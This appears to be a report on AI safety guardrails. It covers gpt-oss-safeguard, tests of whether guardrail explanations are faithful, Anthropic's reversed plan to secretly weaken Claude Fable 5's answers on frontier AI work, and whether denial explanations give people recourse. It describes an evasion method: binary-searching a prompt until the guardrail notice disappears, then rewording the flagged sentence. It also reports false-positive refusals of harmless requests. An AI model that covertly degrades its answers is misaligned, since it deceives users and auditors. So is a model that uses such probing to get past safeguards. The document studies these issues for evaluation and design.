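### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that anyone can download, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model writes a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) followed by a conclusion. Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy with every request. Developers can therefore change the rules by editing the policy, and auditors can compare the reasoning with the exact wording the model received.

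OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models from its general gpt-oss models but doesn't describe the training examples. It based them on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded judgments matching those of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that training didn't directly reward or penalize the models' reasoning text.

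In OpenAI's hardest test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right about every one. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 32.5% for the model it came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy. But a model that is wrong about one policy can give a user the wrong reason for a block. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than these models.

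| | LEG, largest version | LR-GUARD | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 304 million | 8 billion | About 120 billion |
| F1 on AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 | Not reported |
| F1 on WildGuardMix | 87.7 | 88.9 | Not reported |
| F1 on ToxicChat | 78.6 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| Time per prompt on an Nvidia H100 chip | 15 milliseconds | 505 milliseconds, or 2,800 with the trace | Not reported |
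| Checks on the reasons | Match with marked words, removal test | Match with marked words and with ARBITER's text | None reported |

The F1 scores for LEG and LR-GUARD come from versions trained on data from the same collection as the test set, while OpenAI gave its model a short handwritten policy for ToxicChat. OpenAI publishes no timings but calls the model time- and compute-intensive. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

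### Faithful or only plausible

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes plausible reasons, which people agree with, from faithful reasons, which the model actually relied on. LEG's agreement with GPT-4o-mini or a human expert measures only plausibility. So does its comparison with LIME and SHAP, two general methods that estimate each word's influence by altering the input and recording how the model's score changes. On AEGIS2.0, LEG scored 79.6 and the other two scored below 46, but these scores measured agreement with GPT-4o-mini's choice of words. LIME and SHAP might have picked words that looked odd but did drive the label.

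To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues propose two calculations:

comprehensiveness = score for the full text − score without the cited words

sufficiency = score for the full text − score for the cited words alone

If the cited words drove the label, removing them should lower the score a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. Comprehensiveness measures the first drop, and sufficiency measures the second. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that a faithful reason therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

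Suppose the customer of the invented bank typed "Which fund should I buy to hide my retirement savings from a crash?" and the second classifier scored it 0.81, above its threshold of 0.70. The table shows tests of two possible explanations, with made-up scores.

| Cited words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score for them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hide my retirement savings" | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
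| "crash" | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Both might seem plausible to a bank employee, but only the first is faithful. The tests have two weaknesses. Removing words can break the grammar, as in "Which fund should I buy to from a crash?", and this could explain part of the drop to 0.35. And if a text contains two phrases that would each trigger a block, removing one changes almost nothing, even though that phrase alone was enough to trigger it.

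Islam and Surdeanu ran the removal test on LEG by masking the words it had marked most confidently. On AEGIS2.0, masking three words cut the largest version's F1 from 87.8 to 37.8. On WildGuardMix, F1 fell only from 88.0 to 77.7, so LEG still flagged most of the unsafe prompts without those words. Similarly, when Islam and colleagues deleted every phrase that ARBITER had cited, its average probability for "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to 0.19 on AEGIS2.0 but only to 0.56 on WildGuardMix. They consider the phrases faithful, which is convincing for AEGIS2.0, but on WildGuardMix ARBITER must have relied heavily on text it didn't cite. Neither team reports a test that keeps only the cited words, or a comparison with deleting random ones.

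Written reasoning is harder to test this way, because it needn't quote the prompt. *AdaGuard* (2026) instead compares a guardrail's verdicts with and without reasoning. If the reasoning makes a wrong verdict right or a right one wrong, it clearly had an effect. If the verdict is right either way, *AdaGuard* counts the reasoning as unnecessary, and its training discourages the model from reasoning about easy cases.

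Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested guardrails that write their reasoning before the label. Regenerating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Na suggests that the verdict is usually settled before the model writes anything. Stable verdicts alone don't prove this, since sound reasoning should also reach the same answer each time. But Na also trained a probe on the model's activations at the moment of the verdict and applied it to activations from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

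Na did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, and expects reasoning to help more with policies that need several steps. But writing the reasoning before the label doesn't make it faithful. ARBITER also writes its comparison before the label, and two annotators found that the label contradicted the comparison in about 15% of 200 cases.

*ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that when a guardrail applies a written policy, its reasoning must both support the decision and apply the policy correctly. For example, a trace could faithfully record that the model blocked a question about pensions because it classified the question as a request for investment advice, even though the policy permits questions about pensions.

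### What a trace written after the verdict can establish

LR-GUARD generates its trace after the decision and never feeds the text back into it, so the text cannot have caused the verdict. The trace could still describe what did, but the evidence for this is indirect. Islam and colleagues replaced the activations in LR-GUARD's slots with those from another prompt. The model's confidence in the correct label rose on average when the other prompt had the same label, and generally fell when it had the opposite one. The slots therefore influence the verdict, but the team did not measure whether the trace changed too.

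Two design features make the trace weaker evidence. The adapter that writes it was trained to imitate ARBITER, so a high reconstruction score means the text resembles what a different model would have written. The adapter also receives the prompt along with the slots, and could generate a sensible argument from the prompt alone.

However, the adapter works from the material that comes before the label, so its trace isn't simply a justification of a known answer. The 15 disagreements in 100 cases are therefore useful to an auditor. A blocked prompt whose trace supports "safe" is a good candidate for human review. The trace can also help a reviewer quickly see both readings of an ambiguous request. It can't establish that the guardrail would have allowed the request without the stated concern, which requires a removal test on that request.

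As with any replay, an auditor who requests a trace months later needs the original prompt and the adapters used at the time.

### One stage's reason and the whole pipeline's verdict

Even a faithful reason covers only the stage that produced it. At the bank, deleting "hide my retirement savings" would get the question past the second classifier, but the rule on unverified customers would still block it. The bank could discover this by running the removal test on the whole pipeline. LEG cannot identify the customer's verification status as a reason, because it can only mark words in the prompt, which doesn't include that status.

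When a pipeline blends scores from different stages, as Anthropic's does, one stage's reason can contradict the final verdict. LR-GUARD gives the fixed explanation "safe prompt" whenever its label is "safe". If a similar model served as the second classifier and the probe outweighed it, the log would show a blocked request with the explanation "safe prompt", even though that explanation accurately reflected the classifier's own label.

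For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews, so Safety Reasoner's reasoning can't explain why one user's text was reviewed and another's wasn't. OpenAI lets developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard decide how, if at all, to use its conclusions, so a trace that ends in "violates the policy" doesn't show whether the result was a block, a warning or no action.

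### Whether to show users the reasoning

The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* advises against showing the raw reasoning to general users and reserves it for developers and safety practitioners. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. A user who saw it could read about a rule that the company doesn't have. Software could catch some of these errors by checking whether a quoted rule appears in the policy, but it would miss cases where the model misread a real rule.

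The arguments for keeping reasons mostly concern auditors. Islam and Surdeanu want reviewers to be able to check that a block fits the organisation's policies and the law. Na accepts that a readable rationale is valuable for audits even when it doesn't affect the verdict, and suggests generating one only on request.

For users, highlighted words have advantages over a page of reasoning. They are short, come from the user's own text, and can expose a misunderstanding at once. A customer who sees "hide my retirement savings" highlighted can explain that they meant protecting the money, not concealing it, but this won't help if another stage would also block the request.

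The same highlighting also helps people who want to evade the guardrail, and more faithful highlighting helps them more. LEG's results on AEGIS2.0 show that a verdict can depend heavily on three words. Masking those words may also remove the harmful request itself, so an attacker would still have to find a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, but would know which words to change first. The risk is small for a bank that mostly turns away awkwardly worded questions about pensions, but much larger for a guardrail that blocks requests for help with weapons.

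## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard and the notices that replaced it

Even a bare notice that a guardrail has acted helps people evade it, because they can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to prevent this by hiding one of Claude Fable 5's guardrails from all users, but it dropped the plan within two days.

### The launch and the reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but with more guardrails. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's output to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time.

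Anthropic left another guardrail out of the launch post and disclosed it only in the model's 319-page system card, a report on testing and safeguards. It covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original paragraph, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed methods such as altering the prompt, adding a steering vector (a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction) and adjusting a small number of the model's parameters.

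A weakened reply would still have come from Fable 5, so a label naming the model would have been correct. An auditor with the user's whole conversation would have found no sign that a guardrail had changed the answer.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling it "secret sabotage". Late on June 10, Anthropic apologised and changed the policy. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Developers who use the API, through which other software sends requests to Claude, would get a reason for each refusal.

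On June 11 Anthropic also rewrote the paragraph describing the safeguard. The changelog of the revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges an earlier version of the safeguard, but the new paragraph omits the methods and the estimate of how much traffic they would affect. Anyone investigating a poor answer from June 9 or 10 would need the original wording, which survives in quotations such as Willison's.

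The next day, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives July 1 as the date the model returned, so the visible version of the safeguard must have had very little use before then.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that building a robust one takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so it could launch quickly with very few false positives.

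Suppose a request has 16 sentences and one triggers the flag. If the system shows a notice, an evader can send half the sentences, see whether the notice appears, and keep halving. Four attempts are enough to find the sentence, and the evader can then reword it until the notice disappears. Real classifiers weigh the text as a whole, so the search would be messier. With a hidden safeguard, the evader would have to judge after each attempt whether the answer was worse than it should have been, which is hard because a model's answers vary anyway.

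Probing a safeguard is less useful when its coverage is broader. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that someone who gets slightly past its cybersecurity classifiers reaches only material inside the safety margin. If the same reasoning applies to language-model development, a visible safeguard would need a wide margin and would therefore flag more requests that are harmless.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that a visible downgrade gives evaders an "oracle" for what triggers the classifier, but considers secrecy worse. Secrecy also offers less protection than it seems to against the rivals Anthropic was most worried about. Anthropic had announced that the safeguard existed, and a well-funded laboratory could run the code it received, measure its speed and compare it with another model's, which a student would find much harder.

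### Trust and measurement

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argues that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned", and says he can't trust Fable 5 for his own work building models. This distrust also affects people whom the safeguard never touches, since anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning might suspect it was deliberate. Mowshowitz uses hypothetical figures to argue that having 3% of queries come from people worried about hidden changes would be much worse than visibly downgrading 0.3% of queries.

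Researchers also could not easily tell whether the policy covered them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the line between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry.

Critics also worried about benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter *The Batch*, describes how independent testers handled Fable 5's visible safeguards. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused and another in which every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

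Vals AI could calculate both figures only because it knew which questions Fable 5 had refused. If the safeguard had been hidden, testers would have had a single score and could not have separated the model's ability from the guardrail's effect. Testers had to search for even the visible switches, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded them in a separate log event. The UK AI Security Institute has since added support for fallbacks to its testing software, which records which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

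### What the reported rates show

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This figure is easy to confuse with the one for Anthropic's visible safeguards, which triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

| What someone counted | Share | Safeguards included |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, Anthropic's estimate | About 0.03% | Hidden safeguard only |
| Fable 5 sessions, Anthropic's early data | Under 5% | Any visible fallback |
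| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% | Any visible fallback |
| Trials on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | Any visible fallback |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% | Any visible fallback |

Dividing 5% by 0.03% would be meaningless because one session can contain many requests. The 5% figure also can't include cases where the hidden safeguard acted, because it never caused a fallback. Anthropic also said in the launch post that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, but that would not have been true of a session in which the hidden safeguard had weakened an answer.

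If "traffic" means requests, 0.03% of ten million a day is 3,000, fewer than the 5,000 that Anthropic's January cascade would have flagged. This supports Anthropic's description of the safeguard as narrow. But Anthropic also expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to 30% of their requests. Even if they sent 1% of the traffic, the figure would have been 3%. A laboratory that builds language models therefore had good reason to doubt its results, although most customers had little reason to worry.

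The 0.03% estimate also doesn't measure how many of the affected requests were harmless. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but nobody outside the company could have checked, because the people affected wouldn't have known. Outsiders could check the visible safeguards for false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on June 10 triggered a downgrade. By the time the article came out, the same question received a normal answer.

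Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change, and some anecdotal evidence supports this. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was switched to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 to check and fix the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have realized this without the notice.

By September 2026, however, Anthropic counted frontier development among the categories with the fewest false positives. It gives no figures. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* refers to low false positive *rates*, while its API documentation refers to low *volumes*. A category that few people trigger could have a low volume of false positives even if most of its flags were wrong. Still, the claim suggests that Anthropic could make the safeguard visible without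 many false positives once it had time to refine it, so hiding it mainly allowed an earlier launch.

### What a user sees now

The current help pages for Fable 5 and 5.1 describe the same procedure for every fallback. The user gets a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that answered. The conversation then stays with that model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation.

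Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a less capable model.

The model that answers depends on the subject and on the model the user first chose. The table combines information from the Fable page and Anthropic's equivalent page for newer Opus models, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

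| Subject of the flag | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier language-model development | An Opus model, which the page doesn't specify | Opus 5 | No such classifier |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Listed as a fallback, no model specified | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

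Anthropic's documents are not quite consistent about the last row for Fable. The help page lists attempts to extract reasoning among the requests that fall back to an Opus model, but the API documentation recommends no fallback for them and advises developers to change the prompt instead.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, stored memory, search results and material from connected services. A user who asks for a summary of a long report could therefore trigger a biology flag because of one paragraph they haven't read. Advising that user to edit their message would not help much, because the flagged text is in the report.

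A fallback doesn't guarantee an answer either, because the Opus models have their own safeguards. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, Anthropic again advises the user to edit it and retry. By then two guardrail pipelines have blocked the request, and an edit that passes one may not pass the other.

### What a developer receives

On the API, developers have to turn on automatic fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers Fable 5 and 5.1 as well as newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. The API returns a refusal as a normal, successful response, so software that monitors only errors will miss it. The response usually includes a category and a one-sentence explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

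At launch, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* listed three refusal categories: cybersecurity, biology and the extraction of reasoning. The hidden safeguard had no category because it never produced a refusal. The current list adds frontier language-model development and a general category for other breaches of the usage policy. The category and the explanation can both be empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value for refusals that fit no named category. When both are empty, the developer learns only that a classifier refused.

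The explanation's wording can change at any time. An example in AWS's documentation for the same model and category is worded quite differently and mentions "violative cyber content" and Anthropic's usage policy. An auditor counting refusals should therefore group them by category, since differently worded explanations may give the same reason.

If fallback is on, the response records which model declined, the category, and which model took over. It also lists every attempt. Three details could mislead someone who reads these records later:

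- After a fallback, the API remembers for about an hour which model answered, and can send later requests in that conversation straight to it. These replies contain no fallback marker, because no model declined that turn. A harmless follow-up question can thus get an answer from Opus because of something earlier in the conversation.
- When a reply appears word by word, a classifier can stop Fable 5 partway through, and the next model continues from the unfinished text. The start of the record names Fable 5, so a log that kept only the first model name would be wrong about the rest of the reply.
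- If the fallback model is too busy, the API returns the original refusal. Whether a person gets an answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using Opus at that moment.

All this information goes to the developer. If the invented bank had built its assistant on Claude, the bank would receive the category and decide whether to show its customer Anthropic's sentence, its own wording or only an apology.

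### What stays undisclosed

Users learn from a notice that a guardrail acted and which model answered, and the API usually adds the broad subject. The API doesn't return the classifier's score, threshold or version, or the passage that triggered the flag. Anthropic also doesn't publish the full list of which model takes over for each category.

The missing version matters because Anthropic keeps changing what the safeguards block. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 then relaxed another restriction by allowing users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A programmer could get different verdicts on the same question in June, in July and on Fable 5.1, and the category "cyber" would not explain why.

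Verdicts may also depend on the user's account. According to the help page for Opus 5, Anthropic's work on reducing false positives includes "a range of account trust signals", which the page does not specify. If these signals affect verdicts, two people could send the same text and get different results, and neither could learn why from the notice.

Anthropic has given three justifications for the restriction, so the reason for a flag is less clear than its category. In the system card, Anthropic defended its limits on frontier development mainly by citing the risk of speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later cited national security, giving the example of adversaries using Claude to optimise their chips. The API documentation refers instead to commercial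 terms that restrict the development of competing models. A university researcher contesting a flag might answer each concern differently, for example by showing that the work involves no competing product if the concern is commercial, but the refusal doesn't reveal which one applied.

Some of this secrecy has the same purpose as the hidden safeguard. Marking the offending passage would save an evader the four attempts in the example above, but it would save an honest user those attempts too. They can cost money, because Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output if the category is biology, frontier development or extraction of reasoning, "to disrupt coordinated attacks". This makes probing more expensive without hiding the guardrail, but people whose harmless requests trigger these classifiers also pay.

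### Feedback, verification and appeals

Users who think Claude wrongly flagged their request can report it with a "Send feedback" button. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it doesn't promise to review the individual request or reply to the user. For requests flagged as attempts to extract reasoning, the API documentation suggests that users whose rewording fails contact support with the request's identification number, which lets staff look for the particular case. The help pages describe no formal appeal against an individual flag.

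Another remedy is verification, which changes the rules for a person or organisation instead of correcting one verdict. People doing legitimate defensive security work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, though it doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. Organisations doing life sciences research can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. Neither help page lists a similar programme for machine-learning researchers, the group the hidden safeguard was most likely to affect. These researchers can now see the flag, but they can respond only by sending feedback or editing the request.

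Timing can also limit a complaint. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their traffic with Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. It then deletes the data in almost all cases, so if a company complains after two months, the only remaining record of the request may be in the company's own logs.

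## Denials with several independent reasons

Anthropic's help pages often suggest that users edit a flagged request and try again. An edit works only if it removes every reason for the refusal, and a user who knows one reason can't tell whether there are others.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations explain automated decisions by telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and says it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. Without knowing how the lender's model works, the applicant learns why the lender refused, can contest the decision if the lender has their income wrong, and knows what income to aim for if it is right. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested something similar for credit scores.

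An ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find one for a model f, Wachter and colleagues search for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, y′ is the result they want, and d is the distance between the actual and the altered data. The search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. To calculate the distance, they divide each change by how much that fact typically varies, then add up the results. This tends to leave most facts unchanged. They prefer to give people several counterfactuals rather than one, because the smallest change may involve something the person can't alter.

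A counterfactual checked against the whole system accounts for every reason for a denial. If the applicant also had too much debt, "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" would be false. But many explanations only name a reason, such as "your income is too low", and leave the reader to work out what to change. That reason can be true even if acting on it wouldn't change the decision.

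### The family that fixes the stated reason

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this failure in explanations that language models write. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rules bar families with net assets above $100,000 and, separately, families who own a home suitable for them to live in. Both rules bar this family.

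Google's Gemma-4-12B received the rules and the application and generated an explanation that the family's assets exceeded the limit, citing the correct regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it again because of the home. If the explanation had mentioned both problems, the family could in principle have dealt with them together.

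### What an explanation must cite

Arunkumar V defines the missing property precisely, in five steps:

- The *decision function* takes all the relevant facts about a request and returns "allow" or "deny". It includes the combination rule.
- A set of facts is *sufficient* if keeping those facts as they are guarantees a denial, whatever happens to the others.
- A *reason*, as in the bank example, is a smallest sufficient set.
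- *Goal features* are the facts that define what the person is asking for. Changing them means making a different request.
- An explanation has *recourse validity* if some change to the facts it cites would get the request allowed, with the goal features and all uncited facts left as they are.

One system in the study shows why the goal matters. It rejects software containers that ask for special privileges, but its rules don't apply to updates of existing containers. A developer who wants a new container could get past every rule by submitting an update instead, but that wouldn't create one.

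Because the goal stays fixed, it can be dropped from each reason. For example, if a reason consists of a question's topic and a missing identity check, and the topic is the goal, only the missing identity check remains. If one reason then contains all of another, only the smaller one counts. The central result is that an explanation gives recourse exactly when the changeable facts it cites include at least one from every remaining reason.

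For the first half of the proof, suppose the explanation cites no fact from one of the reasons. The person can then change every cited fact without changing any fact in that reason. Those facts and the goal guarantee a denial, so the system denies the request again.

Now suppose that the cited facts include something from every reason, but that no change to them reverses the denial. The remaining facts must then be sufficient for the denial. Any sufficient set contains a smallest sufficient set, which is a reason, so some reason includes none of the cited facts, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires that the goal alone doesn't force a denial. If it does, no explanation can give recourse.

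A single reason therefore works only if it shares a fact with every other reason. The housing family's two reasons share no facts, so naming only one of them could not have worked. Anyone could have worked this out from the rules before a model wrote anything.

Mathematicians call a set that contains something from each of several other sets a hitting set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this link between reasons and changes for machine-learning models, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to earlier work by Reiter. Arunkumar V claims no new theory. The link also works in reverse, so anyone with a complete list of the smallest changes that would reverse a decision can calculate all the reasons for it. Finding the smallest hitting set can be very hard in the worst case, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive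 Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers manage it in practice. With about ten facts, a computer can try every combination.

An explanation that cites every changeable fact always satisfies recourse validity, so Arunkumar V also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to some reason. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, give an example of citing too much. They compare a refused loan applicant with a successful one, and the list of differences includes credit scores of 680 and 700, although the applicant was refused only because of their debts. An applicant who read the list might spend months improving their credit score instead of reducing their debts.

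### The bank's two reasons

The invented bank's customer wants to ask about this topic, so changing the topic isn't an option. The remaining reasons for the denial are the two classifier scores, which count as one reason, and the missing identity check. The customer can't set a score directly but can change the wording of the question, which affects the score.

| Facts the bank cites | Touches the scores? | Touches the identity check? | Gives recourse? |
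|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Yes | No | No |
| The identity check | No | Yes | No |
| Second score and identity check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row gives only half of the first reason but still works, because lowering one score is enough. Stating a reason in full is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for useful advice.

The pipeline stopped before the identity check ran, so the check doesn't appear in the log. It was still a reason for the denial, because the decision function covers the bank's whole policy, including stages that didn't run. To find both reasons, the bank would have to work from its policy and the customer's record.

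Arunkumar V tested a similar arrangement, a fictional gateway that checks AI agents' actions against eight blocking rules and applies the first one that matches. In 100 cases with at least two reasons, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 named the rule that fired first in 95% of its explanations, accurately describing the early exit, but only 75% of its explanations gave recourse. That share rose to 100% when the instructions instead described every matching rule as applying independently. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the order of the rules raised the share from 32% to 65% without changing any decisions, so a company could change how useful its explanations are just by reordering its rules.

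### Seven rule systems

The main study uses seven rule systems from real sources. Four control access to software or documents, and three decide eligibility for US public benefits. Arunkumar V turned each into a program with 5 to 10 facts, few enough to calculate the reasons for every possible denial. The counts for the benefits rules follow.

| Programme | Denials among all combinations of facts | Denials with two or more reasons | Share of these where no single reason gives recourse | Share of these where nothing the applicant can change helps |
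|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 3,108 of 3,456 | 2,176 | 95% | 45% |
| Federal student aid (Title IV) | 3,428 of 3,456 | 3,246 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing (HUD) | 2,292 of 2,304 | 2,204 | 100% | 86% |

The shares in the table are of combinations of facts, each counted once, rather than of real applicants. Only 12 of the 2,304 housing combinations lead to admission, which clearly doesn't describe the people who apply. The programs also simplify the law. For instance, they model food assistance only for people who live alone. The table does show that a single reason is almost never enough when several apply.

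The last column covers facts such as citizenship or a conviction that permanently bars someone from public housing. An applicant in that position needs to know that no change would help, so they don't waste effort on the reasons they could fix. The study doesn't measure whether the models' explanations include this.

One access-control system, based on rules for the code-hosting site GitHub, behaves differently. Its reasons for a denial all share a fact about the user's role, so changing the role deals with all of them, and each one gives recourse. This contrast supports the argument that overlap between the reasons matters, not just their number.

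### Why checking for correctness doesn't help

Arunkumar V drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one reason from each system, 420 cases in all. Twenty language models received the request, the decision and the rules, and wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. The standard instruction was to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model extracted the facts cited in each explanation, and the decision function determined whether changing those facts could reverse the denial. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict on recourse as the model's extractions for 95% of them.

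The study then tests whether ordinary correctness checks can identify the useful explanations. It reports this as AUROC, the chance that a check ranks a randomly chosen useful explanation above a randomly chosen useless one, so guessing would score 0.5. For denials with one reason, checking whether the explanation named a true reason scored 0.93 among the smaller open models. For denials with several reasons, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models. Two finer measures, how completely an explanation gave a reason and how many of its facts were relevant, both scored 0.48.

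For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused. A company that tested its explanations only for accuracy would have passed all of these.

Using a language model as the judge has the same problem if it is asked about correctness. Three judges each rated the correctness of the reasons 4 or 5 out of 5 for between 84% and 89% of the explanations, and those ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. Results improved when the judges were asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then scored 0.97 and Google's Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A company can use a judge where it can't calculate the answer, but it should first test the judge on cases with answers it has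 calculated.

### Which models give recourse

The five frontier models mostly avoided the failure, giving recourse in 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons. The four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters gave it in 44% to 97%, and the eleven smaller ones in 23% to 70%.

| Model | Names a rule that actually fired | Gives recourse | Gives recourse when told to name every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
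| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-4-31B about which rule fired, but far less useful. Over all 20 models, the two measures were essentially unrelated.

When four open models reasoned at length before answering, their scores rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. All groups still did worse as the number of reasons for a denial grew.

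| Independent reasons | Smaller open models | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models | Facts to change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The bottom row is based on only 34 cases, but it matters for pipelines because each added guardrail can add a reason for denial, and people whose requests fail the most stages are the most likely to get incomplete advice.

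Gemma-4-31B did well only because it could read the policy text. When Arunkumar V removed that text, the model's share fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on housing. A support chatbot that receives only a customer's details and the word "denied" also lacks the policy text.

### What improved the explanations

Asking three models to tell the person exactly what would need to change had little effect, even though it seems the most natural instruction. Their recourse validity changed by between −6 and +2 percentage points.

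Asking for every rule or missing permission that caused the denial worked much better, improving all 14 open models that had started below 90% by 14 to 61 points. Their explanations also became longer. The smaller models cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for ten of the eleven, a larger share of those facts was irrelevant. Combining this instruction with reasoning brought the two models tested to 97% or 98%, and to 84% to 90% on denials with four or more reasons.

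Telling the smaller models to write for the affected user instead of the audit log raised their scores by 14 points on average, mainly because that instruction had no length limit. The three models tested with the four-sentence limit restored hardly improved. Guardrail messages are often a single sentence, so length is a real constraint.

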